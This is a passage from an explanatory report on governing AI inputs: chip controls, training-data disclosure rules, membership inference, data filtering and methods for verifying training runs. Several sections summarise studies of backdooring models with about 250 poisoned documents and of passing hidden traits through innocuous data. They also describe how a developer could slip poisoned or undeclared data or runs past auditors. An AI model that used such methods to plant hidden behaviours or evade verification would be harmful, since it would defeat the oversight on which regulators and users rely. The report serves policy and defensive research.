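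The objection that chip controls concentrate power is harder to answer. If chips needed a US licence to work, the US government could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. A regulator could also use a chip registry to favour incumbents or suppress critics, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. One proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Nobody has designed such a system in detail, so countries that import chips have little reason to trust it yet.

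### Chips and smelters compared

The chokepoint is stronger for chips than for coltan. Western governments have no authority over most of the smelters that process Rwanda's coltan, but ASML and TSMC are in places that cooperate with Washington, and the United States also claims legal authority over many foreign chips made with American technology. In both trades, however, controls fail away from the chokepoint, before ore reaches the smelter and after chips leave the factory.

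A chip is also easier to tie to a record, because it remains the same object and can carry a secret key from the day it is made. An auditor could in principle match the chips a factory made, one by one, against those in the world's data centres. No public registry yet provides the figures, so researchers have to rely on customs totals.

Chips, like metals, lack a fully independent checker. BIS decides on licences itself, but it relies on sellers to ask who their customers are, and a seller that asks too many questions may lose the sale. The independent laboratory that tests the chips in H200 shipments is an improvement, although it does not check who is buying them.

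Controls on chips have a good fallback in physical inspection, which controls on smelted metal lack. An inspector with a right of entry can open a rack, count the chips and test them years after the sale.

### What a count of chips leaves out

If inspectors confirm that a developer ran 29,000 chips for 100 days, they know it had enough computing power for the run in the example, but not whether the chips were training a chatbot, simulating proteins or answering customers' questions. Billing records and power readings might narrow that down if the developer isn't trying to mislead the inspectors.

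Controlling computing power does not control which data a model is trained on, because learning from a pirated novel takes the same amount of computation as learning from a purchased copy.

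## Training data as a controlled input

A developer can add a novel to a training set by licensing the text from the publisher, buying a paper copy and scanning it, downloading a pirated file, or picking up chapters that somebody posted on a website. Once software has cleaned up the text, all of these routes can produce the same string of characters.

### Why data resists custody rules

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) traces the supply chain for training data. People and businesses write the text, and aggregators collect it. One aggregator, Common Crawl, publishes free snapshots of much of the web. Developers clean and sort the text, then train models on it. Specialist vendors sell further data for fine-tuning.

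Unlike ore or chips, data can be copied perfectly at almost no cost at each of these stages. A dataset that would take years to litigate fits on hard drives that a courier could carry. Because a thief can copy a dataset and leave the original in place, its owner won't find anything missing, as they would if a chip were stolen.

Developers also remove duplicates from the data they collect, translate and summarise it, and have models rewrite passages or generate new ones. Hausenloy and colleagues worry most about generated data, because a developer can produce it without buying or collecting anything that a regulator could notice.

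Governments have four ways to control data. Disclosure rules make a developer describe what it used, and consent and licensing rules require permission. Filtering removes material before training, and access restrictions keep hazardous datasets away from most people. A developer can satisfy one kind of rule and break another. For example, a developer that trains on pirated books and lists them accurately can meet a disclosure rule while breaking a licensing rule.

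### The EU's public summary

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how much detail the summary must give about each source.

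| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, meaning those above 3 percent of all the public datasets used for that type of content; a general description of the rest |
| Websites the developer scraped | Names of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates, and the top 10 percent of web domains by amount taken |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
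| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Users' data | Which products it came from |
| Data generated by AI for training | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |

These thresholds leave a lot out. If a developer uses 40 public text datasets of equal size, each makes up 2.5 percent of the total, and the developer needn't name any of them. If it scrapes a million websites, it must list 100,000, and a novelist's own site is probably among the other 900,000. (Small companies can list fewer.) It reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle one covering 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether the 10 percent threshold applied to each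 type of content or to everything together.

The Commission meant the summary to be incomplete, because it wanted to help rightsholders without exposing trade secrets such as the exact mix of sources. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, won't check whether a developer used a particular work. The summary can at best give an author a lead. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that an author who sues must still prove in a national court that the developer used the work.

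### What developers have published

By March 24, 2026, only four providers had published a summary, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The AI Office couldn't enforce the rule until August. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that providers were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first full report.

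Enforcement brought many more public summaries. On August 7 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and 20 models without one. By December 2 the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. A little over a third were missing in both counts, though the comparison is rough because one summary can cover several models.

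The Lab, a research group in Dublin, also grades the summaries. Of the 64 it had graded by December, 27 got D+ or lower for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The best grades went to small developers such as Pleias, which got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. So a detailed summary is feasible, at least for a developer with less data and less to fear from listing it. The grades reflect the Lab's own reading of the law, and the AI Office may accept a summary that the Lab graded poorly.

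Some omissions are hard to defend under any interpretation. In August the Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which snapshot, so an author couldn't check whether a page was in it. Some didn't name their crawlers, so website owners don't know which ones to block.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials had asked more than 30 companies how they follow copyright rules. Some of those companies had published no summary.

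### California's law in court

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of them: where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained its model Grok on a particular drawing. The summary might give the illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require developers to list individual works.

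xAI objected even to this and sued days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim, in its complaint, that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law during the case. xAI presented its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on November 18, and the court had not published a decision by November 28.

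Supporters of the law have two replies. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that disclosure lets people choose between them. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI is claiming personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others as its own secret, and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. xAI's objection is strongest against publishing the exact mix of sources, which may reflect years of experiments, and weaker against naming a website that anyone can read.

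The deeper obstacle is that disclosing training data invites lawsuits. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, call this a perverse incentive, since a developer that says nothing is harder to sue than one that publishes an honest list. They suggest that authorities consider legal protection for developers that disclose. This would produce better records, but it would harm authors if it also took away their claims against developers.

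### Consent and licences

A developer that wants to respect dataset licences first has to know what they are. The Data Provenance Initiative, whose researchers include Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets in its 2023 audit. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 percent of the time and had error rates above 50 percent. Longpre and colleagues say the records are worst for collections that bundle hundreds of older datasets, because each rebundling can drop the original source and terms. In 2024, they concluded that no complete system for data provenance existed.

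Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect some or all of their pages. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. Within about a year, owners had fully restricted roughly 5 percent of all the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

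EU law gives some force to rightsholders' refusals, because its exception for text and data mining doesn't apply where they have reserved the right. But a notice on one website doesn't cover a copy that a reader posted on another, or a snapshot that an aggregator took the year before. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that the EU's data-protection board is also drafting guidelines on web scraping for generative AI and opened a consultation on them in July 2026.

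The blog Data Leverage proposes recording permission instead of trying to block every scraper. A doctor might sign a statement that she wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training a medical chatbot. Buyers who cared about medical expertise would then prefer models backed by such statements, which would give developers a reason to pay for them. The blog acknowledges that this adds costs for everyone involved. The approach also helps only with data that a developer wants to advertise, because even good evidence that many doctors agreed doesn't show how the developer got the other books in the training set.

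### What lawsuits have revealed

The most detailed public evidence about books in training sets has come from American courts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned paper books. He held that training on books was fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying under American law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Authors who sued Meta learned from its internal messages that staff had downloaded books from a pirate library.

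In both cases the evidence came from files that the court could force the company to hand over. Nobody had worked out the same facts from the model's answers.

A European case shows the position of a publisher without such files. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's highest court on November 3 about a claim by the publisher Like Company against Google. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The chatbot had presumably retrieved the articles from the web to answer users' questions. The court has not yet ruled. The EU's public summary wouldn't have helped much with retrieval, since its mandatory sections leave out material that a model only retrieves.

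### Testing a model for a particular book

An author without access to the files might try a membership inference test, which examines the model itself for signs that a certain document was in its training set. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trained on, so the tester measures how well it predicts each word of the document and compares the score with its scores on documents it hasn't seen. An unusually good score counts as evidence that the model trained on the document.

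Tests for whether a document was in a model's training data usually have only a faint signal to detect, because a large model sees most documents only once or a few times among trillions of words. Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that these tests barely beat guessing in most settings.

A publisher can strengthen a faint signal by testing many documents together. Suppose a test flags 50 percent of the documents a model has never seen and 52 percent of those in its training set. A flag on one article is almost no evidence that the model was trained on it. But across 10,000 independent articles, the share flagged has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so 52 percent is four standard deviations above the 50 percent expected if the model had never seen them.

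The same arithmetic also strengthens any bias in the test. To know that articles outside the training data score 50 percent, the publisher needs articles that the model certainly wasn't trained on, and the obvious choice is articles published after its release. Those discuss newer events in newer words, which would be harder for the model to predict anyway. If that alone accounts for two percentage points, the publisher gets the same impressive result from a model that was never trained on its archive. Duan and colleagues found that such differences explained some of the apparent successes of earlier tests.

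A fairer test needs preparation before training. The publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, posts it on its website and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the posted string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it more easily than all the others. Zhang and colleagues recommend tests of this type in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). The posted string is a form of canary token, which Hausenloy and colleagues want data producers to plant.

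Even this test can fail to detect use. A developer's cleaning software might delete the string and keep the article, and an author can't add a string to existing copies of an older book. The only other evidence for such a book is the model reproducing long passages word for word. That is strong evidence that some copy was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the copy was pirated, purchased or quoted at length on a blog.

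### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer can leave hazardous documents out of the training set. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to decide which to drop. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power needed for training.

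The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, over ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. They did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards that the developer added after training.

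Filtering the training data did not stop the models from using the relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

A later experiment suggests that filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens, which did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. For their largest models, filtering meant that learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power.

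Hausenloy and colleagues would require frontier developers to filter their training data. Government safety agencies would set the criteria, and auditors would check that the filter works. An auditor could do this by running the agreed filter again on the stored data, which is easier than tracing each document's owner. Deciding what to remove is the hard part. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism. Much the same is true of malicious software.

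### Why a little bad data can matter

Prohibited material that slips into training data can do harm out of proportion to its share of the data, unlike ore in a conflict-mineral scheme. If 1 percent of the ore in a shipment comes from a militia's mine, the militia gets about 1 percent of the money, so a small leak does a small amount of harm.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning, in which someone plants documents in training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase. The team, like most researchers, had expected that an attacker would need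 to control a certain share of the data.

These models are much smaller than frontier ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. More complicated behaviours may need more documents, and later training may remove some of them. But the finding undermines any rule that controls only proportions. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026), for example, proposes that regulators set upper and lower limits on the share of each category of data in a training set. Such limits could correct an imbalance, but a category within its limit can still contain 250 poisoned documents.

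Spot checks are unlikely to catch poisoned documents. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, an auditor who draws 10,000 at random has about a 0.25 percent chance of drawing even one of them. A record of where each document came from would be more useful, because investigators who found one poisoned document could then remove everything else from the same source.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

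Sometimes an inspector could read every training document and still find nothing wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences containing only numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the fine-tuning.

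The effect also occurred with harmful tendencies, and it persisted after filters removed suspicious numbers. It seems to depend on the two models having the same origin, because the trait generally didn't pass on when Cloud and colleagues used a different model as the student. The likely reason is that the numbers carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's parameters, which push matching parameters in the same direction but don't have this effect on a different model.

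This gives provenance an advantage over inspecting the data. A developer that knows which model generated a dataset, and how that model behaves, can decide whether to trust the dataset. The EU's template covers part of that record by requiring developers to name any marketed model whose output they used for training, including through distillation.

### Restricting hazardous datasets

Hausenloy and colleagues would put data that is too dangerous to publish behind licences, background checks or paywalls. Data sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, when an order is unusually large or the data is sensitive. Owners of hazardous documents could also put canary tokens in them and register the tokens with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers which tokens to look for, and developers would have to exclude any document containing one.

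Restricting access to listed datasets is the control most like a chip licence, because a few laboratories or archives may hold the only copies. It works only until the first leak, after which anyone can copy the data. A broad list would also heavily burden ordinary science, so this control suits new and narrow collections much better than anything already on the web. Tokens that mark documents for exclusion from training can be removed, like tags on sacks of ore. They protect against careless collection, but somebody who wants a document can copy its text without the token.

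### Requiring human-made data

Suppose a government requires a model to learn only from human writing, perhaps to stop errors and traits from passing between models. The government chose to regulate inputs because AI output can pass for human work, but that output can also end up in the training data. An inspector who can't tell whether a person wrote one essay can't tell whether people wrote all ten million essays in a training set.

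Detectors reduce this problem more than one might expect. Suppose 5 percent of the ten million documents, or 500,000, are AI-written. A detector as good as the best ones on long, unedited prose would catch 97 percent of them and miss 15,000, or about 0.16 percent of the remaining documents. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, it would wrongly remove fewer than 1,000 human documents. At $27 per thousand documents, the lower price that Desai and colleagues reported, checking all ten million would cost $270,000. An auditor who only wanted to estimate the AI share could check a sample of 10,000 for $270.

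These figures hold only if nobody is trying to hide anything. If a developer generated the 500,000 documents with a base model, 454,000 would go undetected at the 9.2 percent detection rate that Anand and colleagues found for such text. Short passages, code and human drafts reworked by a model would also be hard to sort. A rule requiring human-made data can therefore keep out ordinary AI text from the web, but it can't stop a developer who is determined to use AI text.

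An old date is better evidence of human authorship than a detector's score. If a library can prove that it archived a page in 2015, no modern language model wrote it. Developers can rely on such archives for older knowledge, but not for anything that happened since. For recent writing, somebody has to keep a record while the author works, and developers have to trust whoever kept it.

### The five questions for data

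Training data has no chokepoint like a chip factory. The nearest equivalents are large aggregators such as Common Crawl, commercial vendors, and frontier developers, who are few enough for an agency to visit.

A digital fingerprint of the files can tie a record firmly to a dataset, because the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character. The link between the dataset and the finished model is weaker, since a developer could show an auditor a clean dataset and train on another. Ruling that out requires proof of the training run itself.

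Training data is easy to copy, but an auditor can still reconcile quantities by counting distinct works instead of copies. If a developer holds three million different books and has receipts or licences for two million, it must account for the other million, some of which may be out of copyright. The auditor can also check how much computation the developer used, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion declared tokens should need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the logs record 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer may have used five trillion undeclared tokens, repeated some data or restarted a failed run. Neither check can reveal whether the developer replaced a purchased book with a pirated copy.

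For now, developers mostly check themselves. They write their own public summaries of training data in the EU and California, and outsiders such as the AI Accountability Lab can grade only what developers publish. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that large developers disclose their full datasets to an outside evaluator under strict security. That would address the trade-secret objection better than publication does, and it would let the evaluator compare the summaries with the datasets.

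Tests on a finished model are usually too weak to show that a given work was used to train it, so an auditor needs the training set itself. A duty to preserve the training set and give courts and inspectors access to it would probably help authors more than a longer public summary. It would also mean keeping large stores of personal and copyrighted material that privacy law might otherwise require to be deleted.

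## Proving how a model was trained

A digital fingerprint identifies a dataset but doesn't show which model a developer trained on it. Tying a model to the declared data and computing power requires evidence about the training run itself. The table lists this evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What you still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's documentation | The developer made this claim | The developer |
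| Signed component list | These files match the ones the signer recorded | Whoever controls the recording software |
| Independent audit | Whatever the auditor saw or re-ran fits the record | The auditor, and that the developer hid nothing |
| Hardware attestation | A particular chip ran particular code | The chip's maker, and its resistance to tampering |
| Cryptographic proof | A stated calculation on stated data produces this model | The mathematics and the proof software |

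The usual documentation is a model card, a fact sheet that a developer publishes with a model. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers tend to fill these cards with general, unverifiable claims about training data.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces signed component lists. An engineer sends a model, a dataset and training settings to a service, which trains the model, records fingerprints of the files and signs the list. Anyone can later recalculate the fingerprints and check the signature. The prototype handles only fairly simple models that classify or score images and tables. Its main strength is that the engineer can't swap the dataset afterwards, because the service does the training. A large developer would probably run such a service on its own computers, and the signature would then prove only that nobody had edited the list since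 the developer made it.

How much an audit proves depends on the auditor's access. Ansari describes a four-level scale by Brundage and colleagues, whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues don't think audits at that level are feasible yet.

A chip can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement that a stated process took place. Nvidia's H100 contains a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area meant to keep out even the machine's owner, with secret keys fused in at the factory. In principle, a developer could use it to prove that a training run left out a prohibited dataset, without showing anyone the model. In the work Ansari reviews, the H100 could not yet do this for a job spread over several chips, though Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation. The environment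 may also be vulnerable, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into SGX, Intel's older equivalent for ordinary processors.

### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined hardware, inspections and reruns in one design:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each data-centre chip.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly stops it and computes a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The chip stores the fingerprint where its owner can't alter it.
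3. The developer saves a training transcript. This contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at intervals during training.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, examines them for tampering and reads the stored fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer must supply the transcript of the run that produced those parameters.
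6. A verifier reruns selected segments of the transcript. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.
7. If the transcript passes, the verifier uses it to check whether the run broke any rule, such as a limit on training compute.

The timing in step 2 has to be random, because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could load a different model just before it.

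The scheme samples chips to find training runs and separately reruns sampled segments of a run to test whether the developer's account of it is true. Shavit calculates that, with a snapshot about every ten days, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run that exceeded a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by a factor of two. For a limit about thirty times lower, near the compute used for GPT-3, they would need to examine about 24,000 chips a year. Enforcing the higher limit worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

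### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments and 1 percent of them are false. A segment picked at random has a 0.99 chance of being honest, so 100 random checks find at least one false segment with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63 percent

Checking 300 segments raises this to about 95 percent, and the verifier repeats only 3 percent of the training. The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of segments.

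The calculation assumes that the developer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose, or change the transcript after finding out. The developer should therefore publish a fingerprint of the transcript first.

It also assumes that 1 percent of the segments are false. A developer that falsifies only one segment in 10,000 has a 97 percent chance of passing 300 checks. This is a serious weakness for rules about data, because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to poison their models could fit into a single segment.

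The hardest assumption to meet is that the verifier can tell a false segment from numerical noise by rerunning it. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two honest runs diverge. The verifier therefore has to allow for some difference. If the allowance is so wide that reruns expose only half of the false segments, 300 checks succeed 78 percent of the time instead of 95. A 300-check audit would also have a 26 percent chance of failing an honest developer at least once if the allowance were narrow enough to reject one honest segment in 1,000.

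Developers can reduce the noise by forcing chips to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. A fixed order doesn't prevent hardware faults, which silently corrupt a result about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run of 10 million chip-hours would have about 100 to 1,000 such errors, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off its own changes as hardware errors.

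### Checking the declared data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for checks that take little enough compute to apply to every segment. One check relies on a model predicting a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. The verifier takes some of the passages listed for a segment and measures this advantage at the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the developer trained on those passages at that point, the advantage should jump at the checkpoint just after the segment.

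Another check stops the developer from inventing a cleaner dataset after training. The developer must calculate a random seed from the fingerprints of all the training documents, and that seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes both, so the new dataset won't match the old checkpoints.

When the verifier samples 1 percent of the data, these tests use 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting any reruns. Choi and colleagues ran them mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and ran some on models with up to 1 billion. The tests detected transcripts spliced together from two runs, made-up checkpoints, and false claims to have trained on data that the developer had skipped.

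Undeclared data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test the model on a passage it doesn't have. A rerun can reveal the extra data if it covers the segment of training that used it, but small additions may go undetected. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because nobody can list that data in advance.

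In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present a program that checks a model's training as it happens. The program records a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every update and replays a random 1 percent of updates. They demonstrated it on a 2-billion-parameter model training on two chips, where it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. They describe it as the first such system to work on language models of that size with practical overhead.

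In their tests, the program almost always detected secret additions, removals and substitutions large enough for effective poisoning. But the tests spread those changes evenly through training. If a developer spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates, replaying a random 1 percent of updates would include at least one poisoned update 92 percent of the time. If the developer put all 250 into one update, the chance would be only 1 percent, though the poisoning might not work that way.

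The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, forge or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic work, but a large company with full control of the machines would have the skill and time to attack the program.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. To prove how a model was trained, the developer first publishes fingerprints of the dataset and the starting parameters. Software then translates every training step into equations that only a correct calculation can satisfy, and produces a proof that they hold. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain that existing systems prove the whole process, from the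 data and a random seed to the final model.

The verifier can check such a proof quickly, but the developer needs a great deal of computing power to make one. *zkDL* (2023), presented as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, handled networks with tens of millions of parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used would take more than six months.

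Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it changes only a small add-on to the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that proves one such step on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a policy on permitted data, so that the proof fails if the developer uses a forbidden sample.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a finished model's test scores instead. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the test passages, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves how well the model scores on those passages. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, although this was a sum of component timings and not a complete proof. Such a proof could support a claim about what a model can do,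 but it can't show whether the developer pirated the training data.

For frontier training, an earlier estimate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite put the overhead of a full proof at about 500,000 times. Their own design, published in June 2026, replaces the full proof with random sampling:

- The developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step.
- Devices on the network cables between machines take fingerprints of the traffic, so that the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
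- The auditor picks results at random, and the developer proves that they are correct.

The sampling formula is the same as for reruns. With 4,605 random checks, an auditor would have about a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of a result.

They estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. But no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each parameter, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. They call producing one the riskiest step and say failure would force a redesign. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Both are increasingly important at the frontier.

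### Testing whether one model descends from another

Some tests need no record of training. Suppose a developer says it trained a model from scratch, but a rival suspects the developer started from the rival's open-weight model.

If the parameters of both models are available, a tester can compare them directly. A network's internal units can be in any order without affecting its output, so two models that started from different random parameters would share an order only by chance. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps the order of the original. The tester measures how well the units match in their actual order, then shuffles one model's units 999 times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the actual order gives a better match than every shuffle, the models are probably related. By design, this test wrongly links only about one unrelated pair in 1,000. Someone could hide a copy by shuffling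 its units, so a test that can detect such copies has to match up the two models' units first.

A behavioural test can work when the suspect model is available only as an online service. Liu and Sharma cite evidence that a language model retains a rough trace of the order in which it saw its training data. The rival can check whether the suspect model predicts passages better the later they came in the rival's training run. If that order was random, an unrelated model's predictions shouldn't follow it, and the rival can again use shuffled orders to set the false-positive rate.

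Similar writing, such as Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude, is much weaker evidence of descent than matching parameters, because distillation could produce it without anyone copying parameters. Even a reliable parameter match shows only that two models have a common origin, not what data either developer used or whether the copying broke a licence.

### What a true record can miss

A developer could train one model on licensed books, prove every step of the training, and then sell access to a different model. The record would be accurate, but not for the model customers were using. The genuine tags on smuggled coltan failed in the same way.

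A fingerprint of the parameters is harder to misuse than a tag, because anyone who downloads the model can recalculate it. Users of an online service see only the answers, so they can't do this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular output came from a committed model. At 13 billion parameters, one system took nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through the model, which yields about one word. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, but for now such proofs seem better suited to spot checks than to everyday use.

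A developer might also keep perfect records of ten training runs and not declare an eleventh. No proof about the ten would expose it. Finding the eleventh requires accounting for all the chips, as Shavit's inspections are meant to do, but those inspections don't cover chips that are missing from the directory or too old to log fingerprints.

More recent proposals involve monitoring the whole data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose fingerprinting all the information that enters or leaves it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that the work of answering users naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. If the argument is right, a developer could show, without revealing what else it was doing, that it wasn't training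 a frontier model.

The data's origins can also be misrepresented before training begins. Suppose a vendor sells a developer 10,000 novels with forged licences, and the developer trains on exactly those files and proves it. The proof is sound even though the authors never agreed to license their work. To discover the forgery, the auditor would have to ask the publishers whether they granted the licences.

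### Secrecy, cost and openness

Developers object that verification would expose their secrets. Choi and colleagues' method does require the verifier to see the data, the parameters and the code. To avoid this, Shavit proposes giving the verifier only fingerprints of these files at first. The developer later loads the real files onto an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and only the results of the checks leave it.

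Lawfare argues that this is safer than using human inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of the checking code, while inspectors remember what they see. It cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also prefers a disconnected cluster for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

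Zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the objection completely. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model but usually not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the procedure private too. The auditor would see only its fingerprint, but could still tell how many layers the model has and roughly how large it is.

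Cost is a more serious obstacle at the frontier. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than 20 percent, and Liu and Sharma's 19 percent is close to the upper figure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project 2 to 10 percent, which would add $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million training run. Developers could afford that for a result that a regulator will accept, but nobody has measured the overhead at that scale. Storage is a smaller problem. Saving a 405-billion-parameter model after each of 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre.

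Verification could also favour large, closed companies. A few firms make the security hardware, and outsiders can't fully inspect their designs. Shavit suggests open-source designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys, and would exempt consumer devices. Small developers could also publish their data, code and checkpoints and let anyone rerun a segment of training, which large developers usually refuse to do. That works only if they may lawfully publish the data, so a developer that licensed books only for training would still need a confidential check.

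## Whether inputs determine what a model can do

Even a perfect record of a model's training inputs can help prevent cyberattacks or engineered pandemics only if those inputs predict what the model can do.

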